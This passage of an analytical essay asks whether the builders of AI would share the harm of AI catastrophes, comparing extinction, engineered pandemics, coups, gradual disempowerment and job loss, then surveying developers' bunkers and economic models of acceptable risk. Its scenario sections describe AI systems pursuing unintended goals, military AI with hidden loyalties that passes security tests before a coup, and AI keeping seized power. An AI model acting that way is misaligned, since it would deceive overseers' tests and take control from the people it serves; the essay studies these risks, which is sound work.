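This doesn't rebut Curran's main point. Beck was defending a theory of political conflict, and wealth could buy distance from smog whether or not that theory is correct. But he was right that systemic risks work differently. A house on a clean hill still depends on electricity, food deliveries and police. If those fail together, its owner loses much of the protection she paid for. Wealth may therefore protect people much less well against hazards that stop the rest of society from working than against hazards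 like smog.

Beck and Curran were less opposed than this exchange makes them seem. Vincent (2017), in *Book Review*, notes that Beck told Curran privately that he was going "with Beck beyond Beck". Beck later partly acknowledged that risks are unequal, but Curran (2018), in *Beck's creative challenge to class analysis*, still found significant limitations in his account of class.

The evidence supports a narrower form of Beck's original claim. Manufactured hazards cross borders and class lines, and some of the damage reaches the groups and countries that cause it. But the evidence is against the stronger idea that these hazards endanger rich and poor equally, at least at the levels of pollution and warming people have experienced so far. It is still an open question whether a much larger hazard would.

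### When exposure is enough to change a producer's mind

A hazard can do some harm to everyone without exposing its producers enough to make them change course. Whether their exposure is enough depends on the size of the hazard, the profit from creating it, and their **relative exposure**, meaning their exposure compared with that of other people facing the same hazard.

In the version of the five-factory valley where a smog alert costs each owner 1.2 million euros, all five keep to clean fuel. Suppose one of them buys a second plant beyond the hills that can make up two thirds of her lost production. An alert now costs her only 400,000 euros, so her expected loss from burning dirty fuel falls from 120,000 to 40,000 euros, and she switches to dirty fuel. In expectation, she gains 60,000 euros overall, while the other four owners together lose 480,000. The smog still reaches her, but her relative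 exposure has fallen to one third.

In general, a selfish producer holds back only if

*r* × *H* × *p* > *G*,

where *r* is her relative exposure, *H* is the harm an ordinary neighbour would suffer, *p* is the probability that her own choice adds, and *G* is what she gains from it. Showing that everyone is exposed establishes only that *r* is greater than zero.

Even with a low *r*, a producer may lose by polluting. If an alert cost an ordinary owner 12 million euros, the owner with the second plant would still lose 4 million. Her expected loss would be 400,000, so she would keep using clean fuel. But a shareholder in an oil company has a large and immediate *G*, while any one company contributes little to the damage and much of the harm will come after the shareholder's death. Even if wealth gave that shareholder no protection, the selfish case for giving up the profit would be weak.

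## Which AI catastrophes would reach the people who build AI

In the smog valley, a producer's relative exposure *r* depends on where she lives and what she owns. With AI, it also depends on the kind of catastrophe. A chief executive who would die with everyone else in one catastrophe might gain money and power in another, so each main scenario needs a separate answer.

### Loss of control ending in extinction

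In a **loss of control**, AI systems pursue goals that their developers did not intend, and nobody can stop them. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that opposes building superhuman AI. He argued on the podcast Clearer Thinking that developers grow AI systems more than they craft them, so the systems do things nobody asked for, and developers have little ability to make them care about good things. He expects everyone to die if companies carry on this way until the systems are far smarter than people.

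In The Atlantic's *It's a Weird Time to Be a Doomsday Prepper* (2023), his colleague Rob Bensinger explained why nobody would be spared. He fears systems that need so many resources that they would harvest every atom in the solar system. Such a system would not have to hate people or single anyone out to kill its developers, because their bodies, food and air are made of the same useful matter as everyone else's. Money wouldn't help them, since it protects rich people only as long as someone wants to be paid. The developers' relative exposure is therefore 1.

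A system that needs engineers to keep its data centres running might spare them longer than other people. But the developers are also the people best placed to switch it off or retrain it, which would give it a reason to act against them first. If everyone dies in the end, these differences affect only the order of deaths.

Developers could gain salary, profit and fame in the years before human extinction, but they could not gain from the extinction itself, except in the view of the few people who think that replacing humanity with AI would be no loss. Experts disagree about how plausible extinction is, but that disagreement concerns *p*, not *r*, because extinction would reach the people who caused it.

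### An engineered pandemic

In this scenario, someone uses AI to help design or make a pathogen that is more contagious or deadly than natural ones. Beck's "producer" covers both the attacker and the developer whose system helped. The developer presumably doesn't want the attack and gains nothing from the deaths, but it may have saved time and money by releasing the system with weak safeguards.

A virus can infect a chief executive as easily as a cleaner who breathes the same air, but the executive has more ways to avoid exposure. Covid-19 put the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, in intensive care in April 2020 and the American president, Donald Trump, in hospital that October. Trump's position got him better care than almost anyone else could have had, including an antibody treatment that regulators had not yet authorised for general use.

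How much such advantages would help in an engineered pandemic depends on the pathogen. If people fell ill quickly and the disease spread slowly, anyone with a remote house and a private plane would have time to leave. If people spread it for weeks before they felt ill, many rich people would catch it before they knew to leave. A very deadly disease could also stop power and food deliveries, which people in a remote house would still need. The developer's *r* is therefore probably below 1, but it is hard to say how far below, and it could be close to 1 in the worst cases.

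### A seizure of power by a small group

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that even totalitarian states need humans to staff their security forces, and those humans can refuse orders or overthrow the government. AI could remove this check by doing the work of soldiers, police and officials.

*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways a very small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a country. A head of state or military commander could replace human staff with AI systems loyal only to him. The leaders of an AI project could build hidden loyalties into their systems, so that, for example, military robots would pass the army's security tests and later carry out a coup. Or a few senior people could keep exclusive access to AI that far surpasses humans at hacking, strategy, persuasion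 and weapons design, and use it to gather power until nobody could resist them.

In the last two cases, the people who build AI may be the plotters. If they are, *r* becomes negative in the formula for a selfish producer, because the catastrophe benefits the producer while harming everyone else. Such a producer has only a moral reason to prevent the catastrophe, and may have a strong prudential reason to bring it about.

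Most people in the industry wouldn't benefit, though. An engineer at the plotter's company would lose her political freedom along with other citizens, and the plotter would have good reason to shut down or take over rival companies. If the plotter were a president or a general, the developer would be only a supplier and might lose his company too. Competitors therefore have selfish reasons to fear one another's success, and this fear helps drive the race.

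A coup also endangers its plotters, who could face prison or death if it fails. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* raised another danger: the plotters would have to trust AI systems to take power for them when they couldn't easily use humans to keep those systems in check. Systems with goals of their own could then keep the power. The commenter conceded that if the AI did hand over the power, that would be some evidence that it obeys instructions. But the plotters would get this evidence only after taking the risk. A leader who is sure that his systems obey him will expect to win, but if he is wrong, the coup becomes a loss of control that harms him too.

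### A gradual loss of human influence

Kulveit and colleagues describe a catastrophe that requires neither a coup nor a rebellious AI. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well largely because they cannot function without them. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If AI did most work better and more cheaply, the money would stop flowing to workers. Governments that relied on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to care what citizens wanted, as already happens in some oil-dependent states. People as a whole could lose their influence even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

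Whether developers would share the harm depends on how far disempowerment went. In what Kulveit and colleagues call **relative disempowerment**, people's share of economic influence shrinks, but they may remain prosperous. Owning capital could help keep them prosperous, and people who run AI companies own a lot of it. They would lose influence later than most people and might prosper for many years first.

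In **absolute disempowerment**, people struggle to meet their basic needs in an economy that still looks rich. AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and companies stop making goods that only humans want. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this state to cattle on an industrial farm, which are fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. The researchers think the process could plausibly end in human extinction.

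Owning shares would protect a developer less here than it seems to. An owner has to understand what her companies are doing to direct them, and markets might move too fast for any human to follow. Ownership also depends on a state to enforce it, and governments have seized property before. An owner might keep legal title for a long time and still have no say over what happens to the assets. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who give in to the pressure to hand work to AI to displace those who resist, so a developer who holds back for fear of this outcome doesn't escape it.

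The harm also comes late, so the founder of an AI company could profit and, like Beck's chemical executive, die before most of the losses occur.

These predictions are quite speculative. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume, sometimes without saying so, that AI will keep improving without interruption. If progress stalled while companies still needed many human workers, the developers might keep their gains and never reach the stage at which capital stops protecting them.

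### Mass job loss

Many people could lose their jobs to AI even if humanity stays in control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes one path to catastrophe in which companies adopt AI widely, it displaces people from paid work, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi's interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, many AI researchers believe mass job displacement is coming.

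The people most exposed to being replaced by AI live on their wages and own little. An AI company is in nearly the opposite position, since it sells the replacement for their labour and can charge up to roughly what the customer saves in wages. Some of its own programmers may lose their jobs, but many of them own shares.

Harm could return to the developer through its customers, because unemployed people buy less. Suppose a firm replaces a worker who costs 50,000 euros a year with AI that costs 10,000, and that the worker spent 100 euros a year on the firm's products. The firm saves 40,000 euros and loses 100 euros in sales. Other businesses lose nearly all the rest of the worker's former spending. As in the valley, each firm can gain by replacing its own workers, even though all firms are worse off when they all do it.

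The warning may also come late. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do every task. In that case, a developer could cite rising wages for years as proof that the critics were wrong.

People who lose their livelihoods may also turn against the industry. In a *New Yorker* article on wealthy people preparing for disaster, Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and an early backer of OpenAI, said he had heard this worry from a number of people (Osnos, 2017). They wondered whether the country would turn against the wealthy and whether there would be civil disorder.

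Some hostility has already become violent. In April 2026, a man threw a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, setting a gate alight but hurting nobody (KIOS, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026). Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old Texan with attempted murder, alleging that he had come to San Francisco to kill Altman. He was carrying a document about "our impending extinction", so fear of extinction seems to have moved him more than unemployment did. A few days before the attack, someone had fired 13 rounds at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a data centre (Platformer, *Sam Altman's second thoughts*).

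Such attacks are a form of direct return, but they resemble blowback more than smog, and a company can pay for guards. The councillor hadn't built any AI and probably couldn't afford the protection Altman can.

### How the scenarios compare

The table sums up each scenario from the position of a senior person at an AI company.

| Scenario | Who is harmed | Does money or position protect? | Could the developer gain? |
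|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control ending in extinction | Everyone | No | Only beforehand |
| Engineered pandemic | Potentially anyone, but unequally | Partly, depending on the pathogen | Only by saving on safeguards |
| Seizure of power | Almost everyone outside the ruling group | Yes, for those who seize it | Yes, enormously |
| Gradual loss of influence | Workers first, perhaps everyone in the end | For a time | Yes, in the early stages |
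| Mass job loss | People who live on wages | Largely | Yes |

Only extinction clearly exposes everyone, including developers. Among the other catastrophes, a severe pandemic comes closest, and the late stages of gradual disempowerment might also expose everyone. Job loss would affect developers mostly indirectly, and the leaders of a successful coup would be safe from the harm they cause.

### What is known about refuges

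AI producers can respond only to the risks they believe they face. Several people who build or finance AI have talked about escaping a disaster, and some own places that look suitable as refuges. The evidence for this ranges from their own statements to hearsay.

In a 2016 *New Yorker* profile, which The Atlantic quotes, Altman said he had guns, gold, antibiotics, batteries, water, gas masks and land on the Californian coast that he could fly to. The dangers he had in mind were a highly contagious virus, nuclear war and AI "that attacks us". The list is a decade old and doesn't include a bunker.

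In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told colleagues, "We’re definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI", or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can think and reason at least as well as people. He added that going into the bunker would be optional. This account comes from the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), for which she interviewed some 90 current and former employees, and is summarised in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025).

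In a passage reposted on Slashdot, Hao writes that two other sources confirmed Sutskever often mentioned such a bunker. OpenAI and Sutskever did not answer a request for comment that Fortune sent outside working hours. Hao's account is good evidence that Sutskever talked about a bunker, but it does not show that OpenAI ever began to build one.

People who repeat the story of Sutskever's bunker often leave out his reason for it. He expected governments everywhere to want the technology badly, so the scientists behind it would need protection. On this account, the bunker was meant to keep out people who wanted the AI, so it is little evidence of whether he thought anyone could hide from the AI itself.

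Reports about property are easier to check but give less evidence of motives. PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel became a New Zealand citizen in 2011. According to Exame's *Como os bilionários da tecnologia estão se preparando* (2026), he later tried to build a partly buried lodge near Wanaka, but in 2022 the local authorities refused permission because it would spoil a protected landscape. DW's *New Zealand* (2021) reports that Google co-founder Larry Page obtained New Zealand residency in 2021. Residency alone does not show that someone is preparing for a catastrophe, although Hoffman had told Osnos that saying you were buying a house in New Zealand was "kind of a wink".

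Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta develops AI, has an underground space on his estate on Kauai, Hawaii. Local people call it a bunker and he calls it a basement, according to News Anyway's *Inside the Silicon Valley Bunker Where Billionaires Are Preparing* (2026). Omni's *AI-miljardärer tycks vänta på jordens undergång*, a Swedish summary of a *Der Spiegel* report, says the estate reportedly has an explosion-proof door. Such a door would suggest he wants protection, but it wouldn't show that he fears AI.

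The most widely repeated figure is Hoffman's guess, made to Osnos in 2017, when he was asked what share of Silicon Valley's billionaires had bought some "apocalypse insurance" in the form of a hideaway. He guessed more than half, but immediately added that the decision overlapped with buying a holiday home. This was one man's guess about billionaires in general, so it is not firm evidence about AI developers today.

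RTÉ's *The ultra rich are spending big to prepare for a major disaster* describes how the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff arrived to give a talk about technology and found five rich men who wanted to know whether Alaska or New Zealand made the better refuge. In *The super-rich ‘preppers’ planning to save themselves from the apocalypse* (2023), Rushkoff wrote that such men took their cue from people like Elon Musk, with his plans to colonise Mars. But he doesn't identify the five, so readers can't tell whether any of them helped build AI.

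Other evidence suggests that AI has been a minor motive. In 2023 Ron Hubbard, who sells shelters in Texas, told The Atlantic that he didn't think any customer had mentioned it. His customers worried about nuclear weapons, meteors and the volcano under Yellowstone. NZEDGE's *Inside the Billionaire Doomsday Business Plan* cites an estate agent whose wealthy clients talk about geopolitical pressure and never about the end of the world. By September 2026 Exame listed AI risks among the billionaires' reasons, along with war, climate disasters and popular anger at concentrated wealth. That may reflect a change since 2023, but Exame cites no buyer who gives AI as a reason.

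KPBS's *Why Some Silicon Valley Tech Executives Are Bunkering Down For Doomsday* (2017) reports, from an interview with Osnos, that some of the executives preparing for disaster worry about the technological future they have helped create. The record shows that a few people close to AI have planned for disaster and that Altman at least once named AI as one of the disasters, but it doesn't show that developers as a group expect to escape what they build.

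### What a refuge can and cannot keep out

A refuge works well against a danger that has to travel, doesn't target particular people and eventually ends, such as a virus. It spreads from person to person, so someone who arrives uninfected on a remote estate and meets nobody won't catch it. If a vaccine takes eighteen months, two years of food is enough. New Zealand's reputation as a haven rose sharply among wealthy people during Covid, when the country closed its borders and kept deaths low for a long time. The country also protected its residents, most of whom had no private refuge.

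Civil unrest is somewhat harder to hide from, because angry people can search for a bunker. But they also get tired and run out of fuel, and a crowd in San Francisco is unlikely to cross the Pacific. The weak point is the people the owner depends on. In Vesti.bg's *Оцеляването на най-богатите*, Rushkoff argues that anyone who wants to survive needs neighbours who survive too, since otherwise they will break down the bunker door. One Czech company's shelters start at 7.5 million euros, according to Exame, but an owner would still need guards, and if money had lost its value, he would need to give them some other reason to obey him.

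A refuge would not protect its occupants from a hostile **superintelligence**, an AI far more capable than any human. The AI could find the bunker from building permits, satellite pictures or the contractor's emails. It would not give up, and it could wait until the food ran out. The occupants would also have no surviving society to rejoin. The systems Bensinger describes would not need to look for the bunker, because they would eventually use up the ground around it.

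Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of Soares's institute, told The Atlantic that a bunker would not help in any superintelligence disaster he considers realistic, "even if the bunker were on Mars". A settlement on Mars might outlast a pandemic or a nuclear war on Earth if it could feed itself and make its own spare parts. But the distance would delay a hostile superintelligence by a few months if it could build spacecraft, and the settlers would depend on computers for their air.

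Yudkowsky's claim assumes the kind of disaster he considers realistic. An AI only somewhat more capable than people might fail to find everyone, or people might defeat it after it had done terrible damage. In either case, a shelter might save its owner. It might also help during the turmoil before such a system arrived, which seems to be what Sutskever's bunker was for. A shelter is almost useless against a gradual loss of influence, because there is no moment to go inside.

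### When developers and critics imagine different disasters

Two people can agree on how likely an AI catastrophe is and still disagree about whether AI developers share the danger. Suppose a critic and a developer both put the chance at 10 per cent. The critic thinks there is a 9 per cent chance of extinction and a 1 per cent chance of a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity. The developer puts extinction at 1 per cent and the pandemic at 9 per cent. He also thinks his remote house would cut his own chance of dying in the pandemic from one in ten to one in forty.

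The developer puts his own chance of dying in an AI catastrophe at about 1.2 per cent. With the critic's probabilities it is about 9 per cent, even if she accepts everything he says about the house. When she tells him that he is gambling with his own life, he may think she is exaggerating, and she may think he is in denial. Better evidence about the total danger would not settle this, because they agree on the total but disagree about what kind of catastrophe is likely.

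The gap is wider for a developer who thinks mainly about power. If he expects AI to let a small group rule, the critic's warning that everyone will lose makes little sense to him. He may conclude that he should make sure the group isn't a rival's.

If Yudkowsky is right, bunkers are poor evidence for the claim, sometimes made by critics, that the builders of AI privately expect it to end in disaster, because someone who expected a hostile superintelligence would have no reason to buy one. The owner more likely has a survivable disaster in mind, or hasn't thought hard about an unsurvivable one. Altman's 2016 list included both viruses and attacking AI, and offered the same supplies against each. Antibiotics and gas masks could help in some disasters that AI might cause, and a person can keep them while accepting that they would be useless in the worst case.

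## Whether fear for one's own life should stop a lone developer

Extinction is the AI catastrophe that no developer could expect to sit out in a refuge, so it is the best test of whether sharing a danger restrains the person who creates it. The argument that it should restrain him goes like this:

1. The catastrophe would kill the developer.
2. He believes this, and he thinks the catastrophe reasonably likely.
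3. He minds enough for the danger to outweigh what he hopes to gain.
4. Holding back would make the catastrophe less likely.
5. So he has a selfish reason to hold back.

A developer with rivals might achieve little by holding back, because someone else could build the same system. Suppose instead that only one company can build superintelligence and that nobody will catch up for decades. If the head of that company holds back, the danger doesn't arise. Whether fear for his own life stops him then depends on what he believes about the danger and how much he minds dying.

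### What the heads of AI companies say they believe

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories. The heads of three leading companies thus publicly accepted that AI might kill everyone, including themselves. But the statement gave no probability, so someone who put the chance at one in a thousand could still have signed it.

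Some heads of AI companies have estimated the chance of catastrophe. In an October 2023 interview, Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. In September 2025 he gave a 25 per cent chance that things would go "really, really badly". Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, said in March 2024 that AI had perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance of ending humanity. In January 2023 Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", but did not say how likely it was. Hassabis said in July 2025 that the risk was above zero and probably not negligible, but declined to give a figure.

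AI researchers tend to give somewhat lower figures. Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023 and asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5 per cent on two versions of the question and 10 per cent on a third. The averages were higher, between 14 and 19 per cent, because a minority gave very high numbers. AI has improved a great deal in the three years since the survey.

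These figures probably overstate the personal danger a selfish developer would see. Amodei's phrases cover disasters that a developer might survive, and the survey question combined extinction with disempowerment. If a developer puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent and thinks half of those catastrophes would kill him, his own risk is 10 per cent. The figures also describe the whole industry, and a developer may think his own company is more careful than the others. He may also give a number he doesn't believe, since talk of extinction can make a product sound powerful.

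Other people never estimate the risk at all. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that researchers and policymakers usually dismiss extinction as speculative because it has never happened. They point out that people could reason this way no matter how high the true risk was.

The company heads who have given numbers have not dismissed the danger, and some of them, if they mean what they say, think AI has very roughly a one in ten chance of killing them. About one in a hundred people who attempt Everest die. The premise about belief is therefore plausible for at least a few company heads. The remaining question is whether a one in ten chance of death should stop a selfish person.

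### The highest acceptable risk

Let the rest of the developer's life without advanced AI be worth 1 to him, and let *W* be what it would be worth if he built the AI and succeeded. If he fails, he dies at once and gets 0. With a probability *p* of failure, going ahead is worth (1 − *p*) × *W* on average. That is more than 1 whenever

*p* < 1 − 1/*W*.

If success would make the rest of his life 50 per cent better, *W* is 1.5 and he should accept any risk below one third. At exactly one third, he has two chances in three of a life worth 1.5, which averages 1. The limit is 9 per cent if success would improve his life by only a tenth, and 50 per cent if it would double the value of his life.

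This is the factory owner's calculation with a relative exposure of 1, except that the developer's gain counts only if he survives. The factory owner kept her fuel savings even in a winter with a smog alert.

According to the formula, a developer who sincerely expects a 20 per cent chance of death can still rationally go ahead if success would raise the value of his life by more than a quarter. Critics sometimes say that developers would stop if they believed their own estimates, but a developer may believe his and continue because he expects AI to benefit him greatly.

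### What money is worth to someone who may die

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when a society should adopt an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them all. The figures below are from the working-paper version, Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*. The highest risk of extinction he would accept is 1 minus the ratio of welfare without AI to welfare with it, which is the formula above. The same limit applies to a selfish individual because, as Jones notes, a 10 per cent chance of extinction means the same to one person as an event certain to kill 10 per cent of the population.

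The answer depends on how quickly the value of extra money falls as a person gets richer, which economists measure with the coefficient of relative risk aversion. If the coefficient is 1, every doubling of a person's spending adds the same amount of well-being. If it is above 1, well-being approaches a limit as spending grows.

With a coefficient of 2, the ceiling is low. Jones uses estimates that Americans value a year of life at about 250,000 dollars, roughly six times average annual spending per person. This implies that an average American already has 6 of a possible 7 units of well-being. Unlimited wealth would therefore raise *W* only to 7/6, and a selfish person should accept at most a one in seven chance of death to get it. Jones also assumes that people would become 2 per cent richer every year without AI, so they would receive part of the gain anyway, which halves the limit to about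 7 per cent.

The table gives his limits for a single, immediate chance of extinction.

| Risk aversion | AI raises growth to 10% a year | AI brings unlimited wealth at once | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In a simpler version, Jones lets society decide how long to run the AI. Each year it runs brings 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent chance of extinction. Running it for another year raises people's spending by a tenth in every future year, but has a 1 per cent chance of losing them all those years. This is worthwhile as long as they value a year of life at less than ten times their yearly spending. They now value it at six times, and the ratio rises as they get richer. With a coefficient of 1, it rises so slowly that society should run the AI for 40 years, accepting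 a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With a coefficient of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent, the threshold would be five, below the current ratio of six, so society should never start.

Jones infers that poor people should be more willing than rich people to gamble their lives for higher living standards. This is a strong argument for restraint by the head of an AI company. With a coefficient of 2, someone who spends a hundred times as much as the average American already has 6.99 of the 7 possible units, so he should accept no more than about one chance in 700 of dying in return for unlimited wealth. A billionaire can't sensibly and knowingly take a 10 per cent chance of death for the money, unless his preferences are very unusual.

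They may be. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect a few political leaders or company heads to decide whether to deploy such an AI, and think these people seem exceptionally unafraid of existential risk, judging by their lives and public appearances. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but the article's calculations show how much it would matter. They compare ordinary growth of 1.75 per cent a year with growth of 30 per cent after an AI takes over the economy, discounting the future at 3 per cent. A planner acting for everyone should accept a 45 per cent chance of immediate extinction if the coefficient is 1, but only 0.28 per cent if it is 1.5. (The article's prose gives the lower figure as 0.0028 per cent, but its table shows a probability of 0.0028.)

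That lower limit is far below any of Jones's figures, mainly because in the model people today are so much richer than bare subsistence that they already have more than 99 per cent of the well-being money could ever give them. Nobody has a good way to measure that percentage, so neither model's exact limits are very reliable. Both models imply that people whose well-being has a ceiling should risk very little for wealth alone.

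A developer may also want things that money can't buy, such as a place in history or victory over people he dislikes. Nobody knows whether these desires have a limit.

### What a longer life is worth

A successful superintelligence might also cure diseases and slow or reverse ageing, which changes the calculation. In the last column of Jones's table, halving the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100, raises the limit from 4.9 to 29 per cent for someone with a coefficient of 2. Jones explains that longer life and the risk of extinction are "in the same units", so the ceiling on what money can do for a person doesn't apply to extra years.

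Suppose the developer would live another 40 years without AI and another 400 if he succeeded. If he values every year equally, *W* is 10, and he should accept up to a 90 per cent chance of immediate death.

Bostrom (2026) gets an even higher figure in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average and that rejuvenation medicine would keep everyone's chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07 per cent a year, which implies about 1,400 more years of life. *W* is then 35, and launching superintelligence would increase a person's life expectancy if the chance of extinction was below 97 per cent. Even if AI added only 20 years, the limit would be one third.

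Bostrom rejects the comparison of AI with Russian roulette and instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a risky operation. The patient might die during the operation, but without it the disease will kill him fairly soon.

This argument has reached the people who build AI. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised it in *Import AI 445*, an issue of his newsletter, though that doesn't mean he accepts it.

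Bostrom's 97 per cent depends heavily on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Many people care less about what happens to them later, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At a continuous rate of 3 per cent, a year of life counts for 55 per cent of its full value if it is 20 years away, 30 per cent if it is 40 years away and 5 per cent if it is a century away. Forty years are then worth about 23.3 undiscounted years, and 400 years about 33.3. *W* falls from 10 to 1.43, and the acceptable risk falls from 90 per cent to about 30 per cent. Living for ever would hardly raise the acceptable risk, because at this rate even an endless life is worth only 33.3 years.

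The result also depends on how one models an ordinary lifespan. Bostrom assumes that people have the same chance of dying each year, rather than exactly 40 years left to live. With his death rates, a 3 per cent discount rate lowers the limit to about 44 per cent. If life after superintelligence were also twice as good, the limit would rise to about 72 per cent.

A patient person should therefore accept a higher risk of death for the chance of a very long life than an impatient person should. The impatient person puts little value on the centuries he might gain, but he does value the next few decades, which he would be risking. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the highest acceptable risk of death in the 40-against-400 case is about 14 per cent. Growiec and Prettner cite a review of experiments in which adults discounted the future at about 33 per cent a year on average. At that rate,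 a 400-year life would justify practically no risk of immediate death. But individual rates vary a great deal with context, and few people would, on reflection, apply such a high rate to their own survival.

Bostrom also allows for each added year of life being worth somewhat less than the one before. He observes that few people would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them on the spot. He represents this decline in value with a coefficient of 0.26, which he takes from health economics. Applied directly to the number of years, the coefficient describes a person who would refuse the coin flip but accept up to a 40 per cent chance of death to double his remaining life, a gamble many people would probably also refuse.

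### Stopping and waiting

The 97 per cent limit comes from comparing launching superintelligence now with never launching it. A lone developer can also wait while researchers make the system safer, and fear for his own life is a much better reason to wait than to never launch.

Suppose launching now carries a 20 per cent chance of extinction and launching in five years carries 10 per cent. At Bostrom's average death rate of one in forty a year, a person has about an 88 per cent chance of living to see the later launch and about a 79 per cent chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, almost the same as the 80 per cent chance from launching at once. But a healthy 45-year-old with a 0.3 per cent yearly chance of dying would raise his chance of survival from 80 to about 89 per cent by waiting. Most heads of AI companies are closer to the healthy 45-year-old than to the average person.

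Bostrom agrees that young, healthy and comfortable people have reason to wait longer than people who are old, sick or poor. In most of his models the best delay is at most a few years. The developer doesn't need to wait long if safety research goes very fast, and gains little by waiting if it goes very slowly. Bostrom favours reaching the necessary capability quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years, because he expects researchers to learn fastest once they can test the real system. He also thinks it is best never to launch if the risk is extremely high and safety research makes almost no progress.

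### When the danger lies years away

The calculations so far assume that failure kills the developer immediately. A catastrophe that comes later frightens him less. At a 3 per cent discount rate, someone who would otherwise live 40 more years but dies after 20 loses about 35 per cent of the value of his remaining life.

Suppose building the AI makes a lone developer's life 10 per cent better from the start, through income and fame. If failure killed him at once, he should accept a risk of up to 9 per cent. If it killed him after 20 years, he should accept up to 26 per cent, because he would have enjoyed his success for most of the time he cares about. The delay would reduce the danger to his children much less, because they would lose many more years than he would.

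A growing fear of extinction may make people care less about the future. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner model a selfish person who discounts each future year by the chance that he will already be dead. He doesn't care whether he dies alone or with everyone else. If his chance of dying is 1 per cent a year and he comes to believe that extinction adds another 2 per cent, his estimated chance of being alive in 30 years falls from 74 to 40 per cent. A sacrifice that would benefit him in 30 years is then worth about half as much to him, so he spends more today and invests less. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a greater danger of extinction weakens the incentive to prevent it.

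They make an exception for measures that people believe will lower the risk, and a lone developer's decision to wait is such a measure. If his ordinary risk of dying and the risk of extinction are both 1 per cent a year, he can expect to live about 50 more years. Waiting a year removes a 1 per cent chance of losing them, which is worth about half a year of life. If the risk of extinction is 4 per cent, he can expect only about 20 more years, but waiting removes a 4 per cent chance of losing them. That is worth about 0.8 of a year, so the greater danger gives him more reason to wait. The paradox does apply to a safety project that lowers the yearly risk by one percentage point whatever its level, because this reduction is worth half a year of life to him when the risk of extinction is 1 per cent but only a fifth of a year when it is 4 per cent.

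Growiec and Prettner also consider people who care about their descendants. Such people can bear their own death more easily if their children will live on, but in an extinction the children would die too. A developer who loves his children therefore has more to fear from AI than from a heart condition that is equally likely to kill him.

### Developers who would not mind replacement

Some people in AI don't think it would be a loss if machines replaced humanity. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of AI systems that learn by trial and error, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for a succession from humanity to AI, not fear it. In his book *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark recounts an argument at a party in which the Google co-founder Larry Page defended digital life to Musk as a natural and desirable next step and accused him of being "speciesist". The account is one guest's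 memory, but Page was running Google at the time.

For such a person, extinction is not worth 0. Call its value *S*, on the scale where his life without AI is worth 1. He should then go ahead if

*p* < (*W* − 1) / (*W* − *S*).

When *W* is 1.5, the limit on the probability of extinction is one third if *S* is 0 and one half if *S* is 0.5. If *S* is 1 or more, there is no limit.

However, *S* combines a person's attitude to intelligent machines with his attitude to his own death. Someone may think that such machines would be good for the universe and still not want to die, so he still has a selfish reason for caution. The successor would also have to be something he values. Growiec and Prettner point out that a takeover doesn't require the AI to be conscious, only to have goals that conflict with human ones. They use Bostrom's example of an AI that diverts all energy and materials to making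 paperclips. Most people who welcome digital successors presumably imagine minds that think and feel, and they would have no more reason than anyone else to welcome this AI.

### Sharing a risk without asking

A developer who runs the same risk as everyone else may feel entitled to take it. Sharing the risk does give him a reason to be careful, just as a pilot on board has a reason not to crash. But the pilot's passengers chose to fly, whereas nobody has asked the eight billion people an AI might kill whether they accept the risk.

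In *full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, who is 58, writes that Amodei has more influence than almost anyone over whether Haggstrom reaches 65 or dies in an AI catastrophe first. He calls the case for speed that he finds in recent papers by Amodei and Bostrom "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

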